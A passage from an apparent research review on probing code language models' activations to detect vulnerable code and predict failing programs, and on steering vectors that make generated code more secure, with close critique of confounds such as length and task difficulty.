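Melo and colleagues kept both versions of a function in the same fold, one of the slices of data that they held out in turn for testing. If one version were in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe would have trained on a near copy of the test case. This leakage can lower a score as well as raise it, because the two versions have opposite labels. A probe that has memorised the fixed version as secure will tend to call the nearly identical vulnerable version secure too. They estimated that the splitting method changed AUROC by 0.055 when the probe read the last token and by 0.016 when it averaged over all tokens. Switching between the last token and the average changed it more, by 0.117.

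Copies of test cases in the training data inflate scores when they have the same label. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) measured this by fine-tuning CodeT5+, a code model, on three vulnerability data sets with test cases added to the training data. Adding a fifth of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. Keeping both programs of a pair in the same split doesn't prevent this leakage when a project makes the same repair more than once.

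A small nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units reached an AUROC of 0.635 to 0.644 on single programs, no better than the linear probe, so a slightly curved boundary is not enough to fix the low score. Melo and colleagues leave open whether a larger probe, or one that learns which tokens to read, would do better. Lbath and Amini's probe learns which tokens to read, but it has only modest success.

To test the effect of code length, the team fitted a regression that predicts the activations from length, subtracted the predicted part, and retrained the single-program probe. Its best AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 in all eight models. They describe a similar correction for the direction d but don't report a pair score after it, so the length check covers only the weaker, single-program result.

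Melo and colleagues also tested whether a direction from one family of flaws works on another. On average, it still ordered 83.9% of pairs correctly. For example, a direction from memory-safety fixes ordered 80.0% of resource-leak pairs correctly. Transfer was weaker for injection flaws, at 70% to 75%. The researchers take these results as evidence that the direction is partly general. That seems right, but as with Wiryadi's results on unseen types of flaw, the direction might carry over because it reflects the checks that fixes add. This would fit the weaker transfer for injection flaws, where a fix may just replace one call with a safer one.

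### Control tasks

A high probe score can also reflect the probe's own ability to learn, and researchers use control tasks to measure how much. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced them for probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The random labels say nothing about grammar, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

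selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. This difference is a good argument for keeping probes simple.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but argues that a control task that gives each word a fixed random label is odd. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label.

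Melo and colleagues argue that comparing programs within one language and one type of flaw meets Hewitt and Liang's selectivity requirement by construction. These comparisons remove some confounds, but they don't use random labels, so they don't measure selectivity. Cichoń and Dmitruk did retrain their probe on shuffled labels, and it then ranked 42% to 50% of pairs correctly, about what guessing would give. Overfitting or leakage is therefore unlikely to explain their result.

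Shuffling the labels can't rule out that a probe reads length, because it removes the labels' correlation with length as well as with the flaw. A better control would remove only the correlation with the flaw. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes one control like this for probes on a model's reasoning steps. Earlier steps tend to succeed more often, so the control shuffles labels only among steps at the same position. The control probe can still use position, so any advantage of the real probe must come from something else. For code, one could shuffle labels only among pairs in which the fix changed the length by a similar amount, while keeping the proportion of pairs in which the shorter version is labeled vulnerable.

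### Length and other shortcuts

Length is an unusually strong cue in vulnerability data, but Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating fix reversal* that it points in opposite directions for single functions and matched pairs. Across PrimeVul's training functions, the vulnerable share rises from 0.27% among the shortest to 9.38% among the longest. Ranking functions by length alone gives an AUROC comparable to that of CodeBERT, a small code model they fine-tuned for the task. But the fixed version is longer than the vulnerable one in 81.1% of pairs.

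When a fix lengthens a function, a detector that has learned to treat long functions as dangerous will tend to rate the fixed version as more dangerous than the flawed one. All four fine-tuned detectors tested ranked fewer than half of PrimeVul's 564 test pairs correctly. Among pairs where the fix lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT ranked only 25.8% correctly.

To separate the effect of length from that of content, the team then took 133 pairs in which the fixed version was longer and inserted harmless comments into the vulnerable function at the location of the fix. This lengthened the function without removing the flaw. Before the comments were added, the four detectors ranked 12% to 28% of the pairs correctly. When the comments reversed the length difference, making the vulnerable version longer by the same amount, the detectors ranked 59% to 91% correctly.

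Probes trained only on pairs can learn to use length in the opposite direction, because the shorter version in a pair is usually the vulnerable one. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, a rule that always picks the shorter version ranks about 88% to 91% of pairs correctly, more than any of their probes. So 50% is the wrong baseline for a pair score unless researchers match the versions for length. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes also clearly beat guessing on length-matched pairs, so length doesn't fully explain their results.

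Length might explain much of Melo and colleagues' result of 87–88%, which is about what the length rule achieves on similar data. They report that vulnerable code in DeltaSecommits is 20% longer on average, the reverse of the usual pattern, but a few large deletions could produce that average even if most fixes add code.

Their results across layers are also suspicious. The direction d barely changes between layers 3 and 23, with cosine similarities of 0.988 to 0.996, and it already orders about 87% of pairs at layer 3, after very little processing. Its pair score then drops to 70% at layer 27. This pattern could simply come from the huge activation that many language models have at the first token, in the same few dimensions from an early layer until near the end. Averaging over n tokens divides this activation by n, so the average depends on the function's length, and a difference in means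 on raw activations would pick that up. Melo and colleagues don't test this explanation. An easy test would be to leave the first token out of the average.

Length is the easiest shortcut to measure, but there are others. *VISION* (2025) gives an example in which a safe function reads a setting from an internal source and a vulnerable one accepts it from the user without checking it. A detector could learn to associate some harmless statement in one of the functions with the label, without ever tracking where the setting comes from.

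Pairs help expose such shortcuts, so *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced PrimeVul, proposed scoring detectors on them. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) applied a similar test to recent vulnerabilities. Some detectors caught many of the vulnerable functions, often because they flagged a lot of code, but they rarely classified both the vulnerable function and its patched version correctly.

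### A security fix or any edit?

The most serious objection, which Melo and colleagues raise themselves, is that the vulnerable version in their data is always the older one, so d may separate code before an edit from code after it, whatever the edit was for. They say testing this would require comparable pairs from refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does), and such data hardly exist for C. The one C++ collection they mention has 16 examples.

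The control could use ordinary commits instead of refactoring. Open-source projects contain many commits that add features or fix bugs unrelated to security. Researchers could select those that add about as many lines and checks as the security fixes, and project the older and newer versions onto d. If the older version lies further along d in about 87% of these pairs too, then d marks edits in general. If the figure is near 50%, d is specific to security fixes. Researchers would have to confirm that none of the ordinary commits fixed a vulnerability by accident, but a few hundred pairs would be enough to tell 87% from 50%.

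Commits that introduced a vulnerability would provide a second test. In these commits the newer version is the vulnerable one, so a direction that marks vulnerability and one that marks older code would rank the two versions in opposite order.

The closest existing evidence supports the objection. In 125 of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the patch removed code, and their probes ranked a median of 55% of these pairs correctly, which is close to guessing. A probe that detected the flaw should have done better. The sample is small, and their probes differ from d. Still, until someone runs the test on ordinary commits, the 87–88% figure is best read as a measure of how well d detects security patches rather than vulnerabilities.

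### Why synthetic and model-written code is easier

Probes tend to score higher on synthetic or model-written Python than on real C commits. Yan and Yao's layer probes, for example, reach 71% to 87%. Lbath and Amini dismiss the data in some earlier probing studies as toy datasets. Fine-tuned detectors show the same pattern. Bian and colleagues cite work by Chakraborty and others in which models that did well on synthetic code did much worse on real code.

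Less variation between programs could explain much of this. Programs from one generator or one set of short tasks are similar in length, style and subject, which makes σ smaller. In the formulas above, halving σ with δ unchanged raises the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78 and the best accuracy from 61% to 70%, even though the model represents the flaw no better. In the worked example, if the secure programs were at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 and the gap were still 0.3, a threshold of 5.15 would separate the classes perfectly.

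The flaws also differ in how visible they are. An insecure Python snippet often contains a telltale call, but in C the flaw is often a missing check. Labels from real commits are also often wrong. Labels for pairs written to illustrate a flaw are more reliable because the writer knows which version has it.

Synthetic data may also add its own shortcuts. A language model asked to write an insecure version of a program might also make it shorter or simpler, and a probe could learn that difference.

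These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in language, code origin and flaw type. Wiryadi's probes did well on SVEN's Python functions, which come from real fixes, so realism alone doesn't make probing fail. A fair comparison would test one model and one kind of probe on a single type of flaw that occurs in both languages, such as path traversal, using real and synthetic pairs in each language.

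## Probes that predict whether generated code will fail

A probe can also use a code model's activations during a task to predict whether the model's code will pass the tests. The labels are more reliable than those in vulnerability data because researchers can run each program. Scores are often higher too, with AUROCs of up to 0.90.

Much of this success probably comes from predicting which tasks are hard. When probes judged existing functions, the functions differed greatly in ways that had little to do with security, which made the security signal hard to detect. Here the differences between tasks help the probe, because models fail more often on hard tasks. A probe that only detects hard tasks can score well overall, even if it can't tell a correct program from an incorrect one for the same task.

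A probe's usefulness also depends on when it is applied. A probe applied to the prompt can predict failure before the model writes any code, but it gives every program written from that prompt the same score. Users can compare programs by applying a probe to the finished code, though by then they may be able to run tests instead.

### One wrong letter in the prompt

In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) measured how much a typo can change the security of generated code. They used CWEval, a set of tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has one set of tests for functional correctness and another for a particular type of flaw. For every token in every prompt, they made 18 altered versions: six with one wrong character, six with three, and six with a similar token in its place. They ran CodeLlama 70B, Qwen3-Coder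 30B and DeepSeek-Coder 33B on every version. The models always picked the most probable next token, so almost any change in the code came from the change in the prompt.

One prompt was for a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. Given the original prompt, DeepSeek-Coder wrote a check that every file in the archive would stay inside that folder. When the team changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check, so unpacking a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the machine. In a C++ task, changing three letters in the word "path" led Qwen3-Coder to paste the user's input into a shell command, which lets an attacker add their own commands.

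Changes near the middle of a prompt did the most damage on average. At most positions, only a few of the 18 alterations changed the outcome, so the effect depended on the typo as well as its position. In Python, typos affected many types of flaw, but only a small share of typos affected each type. In Go, they affected few types, but affected those strongly. Some typos helped. Altering "user ID" in one prompt led Qwen3-Coder to add an input check it had previously omitted. The results were similar overall when the team sampled tokens more randomly and compared ten programs per prompt.

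This fragility makes failure modes harder to identify. If a model writes safe code for a task under one spelling and unsafe code under another, testing each task only once is a poor way to predict how the model will behave with real users.

The team then trained probes on the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether the code would be both functional and secure. They trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and type of flaw in which at least 10% of the alterations changed the outcome. The average AUROC was about 0.70 for each model. It was 0.753 for flaws where the code fails to check its input, such as SQL injection, and 0.674 for flaws that come from one insecure setting, such as a weak encryption algorithm.

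Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a missing check changes the structure of the whole function, which the model may settle early, whereas the model chooses a setting such as an algorithm only when it reaches that token. This is plausible, but they sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand and describe the groups by where the high and low scores cluster, so their p-value of 0.009 is probably too low. They also propose a good test. If their explanation is right, a probe that reads activations during generation should predict insecure settings much better than before and missing checks about as well as before.

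Task difficulty can't explain these scores, because each probe's data covered only one type of flaw in one language and consisted mostly of the same prompt with different typos. But this also means the test prompts are near copies of the training prompts. If typos in one sentence tend to break the code, a probe can learn to detect any typo in that sentence without learning anything about the code that will be generated. The experiment also doesn't show whether the probes would work on a new task. The result isn't specific to security either, since non-working code also counts as a failure. Probes for functional correctness alone showed the same pattern, with averages of 0.731 and 0.675 for the two groups.

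A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 is not accurate enough to reject prompts automatically. If the scores of good and bad prompts follow normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that catches half of the bad prompts also flags about 17% of the good ones. The probe could still help a user decide which prompts to try in several wordings.

### Predicting failure on new tasks

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested a probe on tasks excluded from its training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, wrote one program for each of 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and solved 178 (40%). The probe's input was the model's activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything.

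Di Cicco compressed the activations, keeping 95% of their variance, and trained a logistic regression on them. He repeated this for 50 random splits of the tasks, choosing the layer each time using only the training tasks. The average AUROC on the held-out tasks was 0.881. He gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, but this covers only the variation between splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, a rough calculation gives about ±0.03.

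Long problem statements tend to describe harder problems, so the probe might simply detect length. Length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco used residualisation, which subtracts from each number in the activation the part that a straight line in prompt length can predict. It works in three steps:

1. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, fit a line to the training tasks: predicted h_j = a_j + b_j·n, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt.
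2. For every task, including the test tasks, subtract the prediction: r_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j·n).
3. Train and test the probe on the remainders r_j instead of the original numbers.

For example, suppose the fitted line for one number is 1 + 0.01n, where n is the prompt's length in tokens. A 300-token prompt with a value of 4.6 has a predicted value of 4, so its remainder is 0.6. A 600-token prompt with a value of 6.8 has a predicted value of 7, so its remainder is −0.2. The longer prompt has the higher original value but the lower value after correcting for length.

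Residualising out length lowered the AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842. This method removes only linear effects, so a nonlinear effect of length could remain. That is unlikely to matter much here, because Di Cicco trained three kinds of nonlinear model on length alone and none scored above 0.657.

### Correctness or difficulty?

Length is only a weak indicator of difficulty, and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty itself. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard. If a model solved 80 of 100 easy problems, 35 of 100 medium ones and 5 of 100 hard ones (40% overall), a classifier given only the difficulty labels would have an AUROC of 0.85. These pass rates are invented, but a probe could score about as well as Di Cicco's in the same way, by recognising how hard a problem is.

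His limit of 1,024 tokens per answer creates another possible shortcut. The model would fail any task that needed a longer answer, even one it could otherwise solve, and a probe could partly predict the required length from the prompt.

Researchers can use simple checks to test whether a probe is just detecting problem difficulty. They can compute the AUROC separately for easy, medium and hard problems. They can also regress out the pass rate of several other models on the same problem, which would leave whatever is specific to this model. Finally, they can train a classifier on the words of the problem statement and compare its performance with the probe's.

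A probe that only predicts how hard a problem is can still be useful. A team that runs a small model to save money could use it to send the tasks the model will probably fail to a larger one. But such a probe reveals little about failure modes except that the model fails on hard problems. Problems that look easy but that the model still fails are more interesting, and an overall AUROC doesn't show whether the probe can find those.

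### While an agent edits

Coding agents don't write a program in one go. They read files, edit code, run tests and revise over dozens of steps. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, recorded 22,714 such runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which ask an agent to solve problems in real code repositories. After every edit, the team checked four properties of the program:

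- whether it parses or compiles;
- whether it passes the task's whole test suite;
- whether it fails fewer tests than the original program did;
- whether it fails any test that the original passed.

The team trained linear probes on activations from five layers, keeping all runs of each task on the same side of the train-test split. For Qwen3.6, the AUROC reached 0.83 for predicting whether the code would pass all tests and 0.84 for predicting whether it would fail fewer tests than at the start. Both figures were about 0.10 lower for Laguna. Probes on the middle layers worked best. On SWE-bench Verified, the probes were poor at predicting whether a program compiles, with an AUROC below 0.60. The team points out that over 92% of the programs there compile, so the probes had few programs that didn't compile to learn from.

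Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, which rules out overfitting, but the probes trained on the real labels could still be recognising the stage of the run. Activations from before the first edit are also labelled, when the program is still the original. That program always fails the test suite, because the task is to fix it, and it can't fail fewer tests than itself.

If agents made their first edit halfway through each run, and half of the edited programs passed, a probe that detected only whether the agent had edited anything yet would have an AUROC of 0.83. The real proportions are certainly different, but a fairer test would still leave out everything before the first edit. Agents also run tests and read the results, so a probe may detect a recent failure message in the text rather than any judgement about the code.

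Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program k steps later. For Laguna, the AUROC for passing all tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 over 25 steps on SWE-bench Verified, and from about 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-bench Pro. They conclude that agents represent programs up to about 25 steps before writing them.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The median run had 52 steps but only two edits, so the program is often unchanged ten steps later, and a probe that reads its present state will seem to predict the future. The probe may also detect task difficulty, which stays the same throughout a run. That would fit the AUROC 50 steps ahead, which was still about 0.52 on Verified and 0.60 on Pro. But difficulty alone would keep the AUROC flat as the prediction distance grows, and it fell steeply. One could test for planning by keeping only the cases in which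 an edit changes the label between the current step and the predicted one.

These doubts matter less to someone who wants to monitor an agent. A score that drops during a run could prompt a closer look, whatever the reason for the drop. To be useful, though, the score would have to predict failure better than simple signals such as the number of steps so far and the latest test results.

### After the code is written

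*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) introduces *OPENIA*, a probe that predicts whether finished code is correct. The probe is a nonlinear classifier with two hidden layers that reads the model's last-layer activation at the last token it generated. The team tested it on five models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, which wrote ten programs for each task.

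On new tasks from the same benchmark, OPENIA classified 73% to 79% of programs correctly. A classifier based on CodeT5+, a separate code model, used only the programs' text and reached 66% to 70%. The activations therefore contain information that this text classifier did not capture.

On DevEval, whose tasks require code that fits into an existing project, OPENIA's accuracy was 75% to 86%. This is little or no better than always predicting failure, since the models failed 75% to 88% of the time. OPENIA's F1 scores are somewhat better than that rule would achieve, so the probe does have some predictive value.

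Bui and colleagues also divided the tasks by difficulty, using the models' own ratings. OPENIA did well on easy and hard tasks and worse on medium ones. They suggest that the activations show the model's confidence, which is less distinct for medium tasks. A probe that recognised only difficulty would produce the same pattern, because it could predict success on easy tasks and failure on hard ones but would have to guess on tasks the model solves about half the time.

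The best evidence on this point comes from *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), which compares reading positions on four recent models (Qwen3-Coder, GPT-OSS-20B, Nemotron-3-Nano and Olmo 3.1 32B). For each model, Klassert used over 10,000 programs from LiveCodeBench and as many from BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely heavily on software libraries. He kept all programs for a task in the same part of the split. Most of his classifiers were sets of decision trees, which did about as well as small neural networks.

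| Model | LiveCodeBench, first token of the response | LiveCodeBench, last token of the code | BigCodeBench, first token of the response | BigCodeBench, last token of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

On LiveCodeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.78 to 0.86 at the first token of the response, before the model had written any code. Probing after the code was finished added only 0.04 to 0.09. Most of the late probe's performance therefore doesn't depend on the particular program, and task difficulty is the obvious explanation. The lower scores on BigCodeBench fit this explanation if its tasks vary less in difficulty for these models, though Klassert attributes them to the benchmark's reliance on libraries and unstated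 assumptions.

He found little benefit in using activations from more than one token of the response. Combining the first and last tokens didn't help consistently. A network given the activations at every code token beat the best single-token probe in only one of eight cases. When given only the activations at the ends of lines, it did so in three of eight, all on BigCodeBench.

In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) argue that no fixed layer or token suits every model. In their comparison, the last token of the response worked best for DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder, and the last token of the code worked best for Code Llama. Their method, *AutoProbe*, therefore collects activations from several layers at the first and last tokens of the response and of the code, and learns how much weight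 to give each. It predicts whether code compiles, works and is secure. For security, their largest reported gain in accuracy over OPENIA is 18%. Klassert read only the final layer, so learning which layers to use could well help there.

### Finding the faulty line

Klassert also tried to locate errors within a program. To get labels, he had a model repair each incorrect program and marked the lines that the repair changed. He checked 100 of the labelled samples by hand and found that nearly 90% were labelled correctly.

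When correct and incorrect programs were mixed, the probes ranked faulty lines above sound ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76. These rankings worked badly as yes-or-no warnings, partly because faulty lines were rare. Even with the best threshold, the F1 score reached only 0.32.

The task is easier if the user already knows that the program is wrong. In the best case, at least one of the three highest-scoring lines was faulty in 81% of incorrect programs. How good that result is depends on how common faulty lines are. In Qwen3-Coder's incorrect programs, 42% of lines are labeled faulty. If these were spread evenly across programs, three lines picked at random would include a faulty one about 80% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, 17% of lines are labeled faulty, and random picks would succeed about 43% of the time under the same assumption. Programs with only one or two faulty lines would be a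 better test.

### Choosing among candidate programs

A common way to get better code is to have a model write several programs for a task and keep the best one. If no tests exist, one option is to choose by a probe's score. A probe that detects only how difficult a task is cannot help with this choice, because all the candidates are for the same task.

A probe with a high AUROC may still be no help in choosing between programs written for the same task. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two tasks, and nine are correct for the easy task but only one for the hard task. A probe that scores every program 0.9 for the easy task and 0.1 for the hard task has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty programs. But the scores within each task are equal, so choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

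When Bui and colleagues used OPENIA to keep the highest-scoring candidate for each task, the share of tasks solved rose by only one to six percentage points. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on new tasks, it rose from 63% to 67%, even though the probe classifies 79% of that model's programs correctly. Discarding every program that OPENIA labelled incorrect raised the share of passing programs by between 6% and 86% in relative terms. This is weaker evidence that the probe can choose between candidates, because the filter can raise that share by discarding all the programs for hard tasks.

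Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, control for task difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same task. They show a model the task with each program in turn and record the activation at the last token. Subtracting one activation from the other removes what the two inputs share. The researchers then centre these differences on their mean and take the direction along which they vary most. The order of subtraction has to vary for this to work well, because if it were fixed, centring would remove the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect programs. They choose the layer using held-out tasks and score a new candidate program by taking the dot product of its activation with the direction.

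In one of their examples, the task is to sum all odd numbers at even positions in a list. An incorrect program loops over the odd positions instead. CodeLlama 7B assigns this program a higher probability than a correct one, and its stated confidence is no higher for the correct one.

On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, choosing by the internal score raised the share of tasks solved by a relative 21.3%, averaged over four models. RankEF, a separate model trained to rank code, raised it by 17.7%. On BigCodeBench, choosing by the internal score gave an improvement of 51.1%, but choosing randomly among the candidates already gave 32.5%. Choosing by the score therefore solved roughly 14% more tasks than choosing randomly, a gain that task difficulty can't explain.

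The score is useful for comparing programs, as with matched pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the score alone can't establish whether a program is correct. A user could use it to pick the most promising of ten candidates even if all ten are wrong.

### Token probabilities, stated confidence and other judges

A probe needs labelled training data and access to activations, so it has to do better than simpler signals. The usual one is the average log-probability that the model assigns to its own tokens:

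score = (1/m) · Σ log P(c_s | prompt, c_1 … c_(s−1))

Here c_s is the program's s-th token, and m is the number of tokens. This measures how predictable the code is to the model, but a common mistake can be very predictable. Another signal is stated confidence, where the user asks the model how sure it is. Ribeiro and colleagues tested one version with seven levels from "very low" to "very high" and another with a true-or-false question. On BigCodeBench, choosing at random worked better than every ranking method they compared with their own score.

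Users may also want a probability they can trust, such as 70% for programs that pass 70% of the time. Klassert compared his probe with methods that adjust a model's output probabilities to match its actual pass rate. He used the Brier skill score:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always predicting the average pass rate)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the probe scored 0.589, and the best other method scored 0.468. On BigCodeBench, the best single-token scores were only 0.04 to 0.11, so the probe's probabilities were hardly more informative than the average.

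Bui and colleagues also asked o4-mini, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, to judge the same programs. On HumanEval, it judged about 93% to 97% of them correctly, compared with 56% to 69% for OPENIA. HumanEval is old and widely published, so o4-mini may have seen solutions in training. The two were much closer on the other tests, and OPENIA was more accurate for most models on DevEval. But o4-mini is now out of date, and current models would probably judge better. The probe's main advantages are that it takes 0.6 milliseconds per program and can run before the code is finished.

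### New tasks, languages and models

How well probes transfer to new tasks depends on which benchmark they were trained on. Klassert's probes trained on LiveCodeBench reached an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.65 on BigCodeBench. Those trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.73 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, well above their scores on BigCodeBench. He takes this as evidence that they learned something general about correctness. They may also have learned to recognise difficulty, which would help more on LiveCodeBench if difficulty varies more there. Within BigCodeBench, leaving out a field such as cryptography or networking lowered the AUROC by about 0.02 or less on average.

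OPENIA transferred less well. Trained on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, and tested on HumanEval, it classified 65% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's programs correctly and 56% of Magicoder's. Always predicting success would have been correct for 79% and 73%. The threshold learned on MBPP may not suit HumanEval, and an AUROC would show whether OPENIA still tended to score correct programs above incorrect ones. Bui and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to differences in prompt wording. When they trained on a mixture of wordings, accuracy rose from 68% to 72%.

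OPENIA seems to transfer well between programming languages, but it was tested on tasks it had already seen in other languages. Bui and colleagues trained it on all but one of the languages in a translated version of HumanEval and tested it on the remaining one. The average F1 score was 0.75, ranging from 0.64 for shell scripts to 0.88 for TypeScript. The probe could have learned that a task is hard from its Java version and applied that to the Python version. A better test would hold out both the language and the tasks.

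A probe trained on one model can't be used directly on another, because each model arranges information differently in its activations. AutoProbe is "model-agnostic" in that the same procedure can learn which layers and tokens to use for each model, but the user still needs labelled programs generated by that model.

| Study | What the probe reads | New tasks, similar data | Different data | What a user could find |
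|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sternfeld and colleagues | Last prompt token | New typos only: AUROC about 0.70 | Not tested | Wordings that may break a known task |
| Di Cicco | Last prompt token | AUROC 0.88 | Not tested | Tasks the model will probably fail |
| Silva and colleagues | Tokens throughout an agent's run | AUROC up to 0.84 | AUROC 0.63–0.78 on the other benchmark, for the two main properties | Runs that need a closer look |
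| Klassert | Last token of the code | AUROC 0.85–0.90 on LiveCodeBench, 0.64–0.73 on BigCodeBench | AUROC 0.58–0.82, depending on direction | Programs and lines to check first |
| Bui and colleagues | Last token of the response | 73–79% correct | 56–69% correct | Programs to test first |
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Last token, after the task and a candidate program | About 14% more tasks solved than by random choice on BigCodeBench | Not compared here | The most promising of several candidates |

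All of these probes return a score without identifying a failure mode. To find one, a user would have to collect the prompts or programs with the worst scores, work out what they have in common, and write new tasks with that feature to see whether the model fails on them too.

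## Steering vectors that change how secure generated code is

Adding a security direction to a model's activations usually makes its code somewhat more secure. In the larger experiments, the vulnerability rate fell by 0 to 15 percentage points, generally with little loss of working code. One direction can work for many types of flaw and several programming languages, and in the only direct comparison it did slightly better than a separate direction for each case.

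Steering may not be the best way to get safer code. The studies compare it with a weak form of prompting or with no prompting, and the reported gains are much larger for a method that changes the model's weights.

### How steering tests a direction

A direction that separates secure from insecure programs may play no part in how the model writes code. To test this, a researcher has the model write programs for each of a set of new tasks, with and without the vector. If the direction affects the code the model writes, adding it should lower the vulnerability rate.

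A lower rate of vulnerabilities isn't enough to show that the code is more secure, because steering may only have made the programs do less. Researchers can check for this by steering with a random vector of the same length, which shouldn't improve security, and by running functional tests on the same programs.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs without steering, of which 80 work, 60 are secure and 50 are both. With steering, 75 out of 100 are secure, but only 60 work and 46 are both. The vulnerability rate has fallen from 40% to 25%, but the joint pass rate, the share of programs that both work and pass the security check, has also fallen, from 50% to 46%, so the user gets fewer usable programs. Researchers can't compute the joint pass rate if they test security on one set of tasks and functional correctness on another.

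### A direction for each type of flaw

The simplest design uses one steering vector against one type of flaw. A small study posted on an online forum in 2025 built a vector against SQL injection for Phi-1.5, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. SQL injection happens when a program pastes a user's input into a database command, which lets the input change the command. The usual defence is to put a placeholder such as "?" in the command and pass the input separately.

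The author wrote 22 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair leading the model towards safe queries and the other towards unsafe ones. The steering vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token. With steering, the number of vulnerable programs on 18 new prompts in several languages fell from twelve (67%) to three (17%). Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the programs, and the author checked the steered ones by hand.

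The drop is large, but the author ran no functional tests and told the judge to ignore syntax errors. In a C# function meant to fetch the employees in a department, the steered query used a placeholder but returned at most one row. At double strength, the model added an endless series of conditions to the query, each ending in a question mark. The author also compared layers on the same 18 prompts and chose the steering strength by trial and error.

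The vector worked best at layer 23, the last layer of Phi-1.5. No later layer could process it, so it mostly made certain tokens more or less likely at every position. Many of the safe prompts contained question marks, and making "?" more likely could by itself produce much of the improvement. The vector is therefore weak evidence of how the model represents SQL injection. The study didn't test prompting, because the author expected it to do little in a model not trained to follow instructions.

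Yu and colleagues built corrections for nine types of flaw and used their probes to decide when to apply each one. Their method, a mixture of corrections, repeats four steps for every new token:

1. The model computes the current activation h.
2. Each of the nine probes classifies h as secure or vulnerable.
3. For every probe j that reports a vulnerability, the method adds that type's correction: h ← h + a(t)·v_j.
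4. The model picks the next token, and t, the number of tokens written so far, rises by one.

The factor a(t) shrinks exponentially as the program gets longer. If it halved every 50 tokens, for example, the steering would have only 1/64 of its original strength at an unsafe call 300 tokens into the program. The method therefore has little effect on flaws that appear late in the program.

The team computed the corrections v_j in four ways. The simplest was the difference in means. The second was the direction perpendicular to the probe's decision boundary, which is the shortest way from the vulnerable side to the secure side. The third was the same perpendicular, but for a probe trained on activations compressed by principal component analysis (PCA). For the fourth, the team trained a small neural network to produce a separate correction from each activation.

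The PCA version shows that a miscalculated vector can badly damage a model. PCA describes an activation by its position along a few main directions, measured from the average activation, so converting a position back into a full activation requires adding the average back. Yu and colleagues first converted the correction itself this way, which added the average activation to it and cut the model's HumanEval pass rate from 79.9% to 19.8%. When they instead converted the two rows of the probe's weights separately and then subtracted one from the other, the average cancelled out and the correction worked. The added average seems enough to explain the first failure, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the space of activations is intricate.

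CodeQL checked the generated code for security. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the vulnerability rate fell from 23.2% to between 14.3% and 17.1%, depending on the kind of correction. On the 3B and 14B models, the rate changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point, and some corrections increased it slightly. The method clearly helped only the 7B model, which had the highest vulnerability rate before correction.

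The team measured functional correctness on HumanEval, whose tasks are unrelated to the security tasks, so they have no figure for how often the same code is both correct and secure. The 7B model's score rose from 79.9% to as much as 82.0%. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because buggy code and vulnerable code overlap. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so even the largest gain is only three or four problems and could easily be luck.

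They also removed parts of the method on the 7B model, using the corrections perpendicular to the probe's boundary:

| Version | Vulnerability rate | HumanEval score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.2% | 79.9% |
| Full method | 15.7% | 82.0% |
| Corrections always on | 18.3% | 77.0% |
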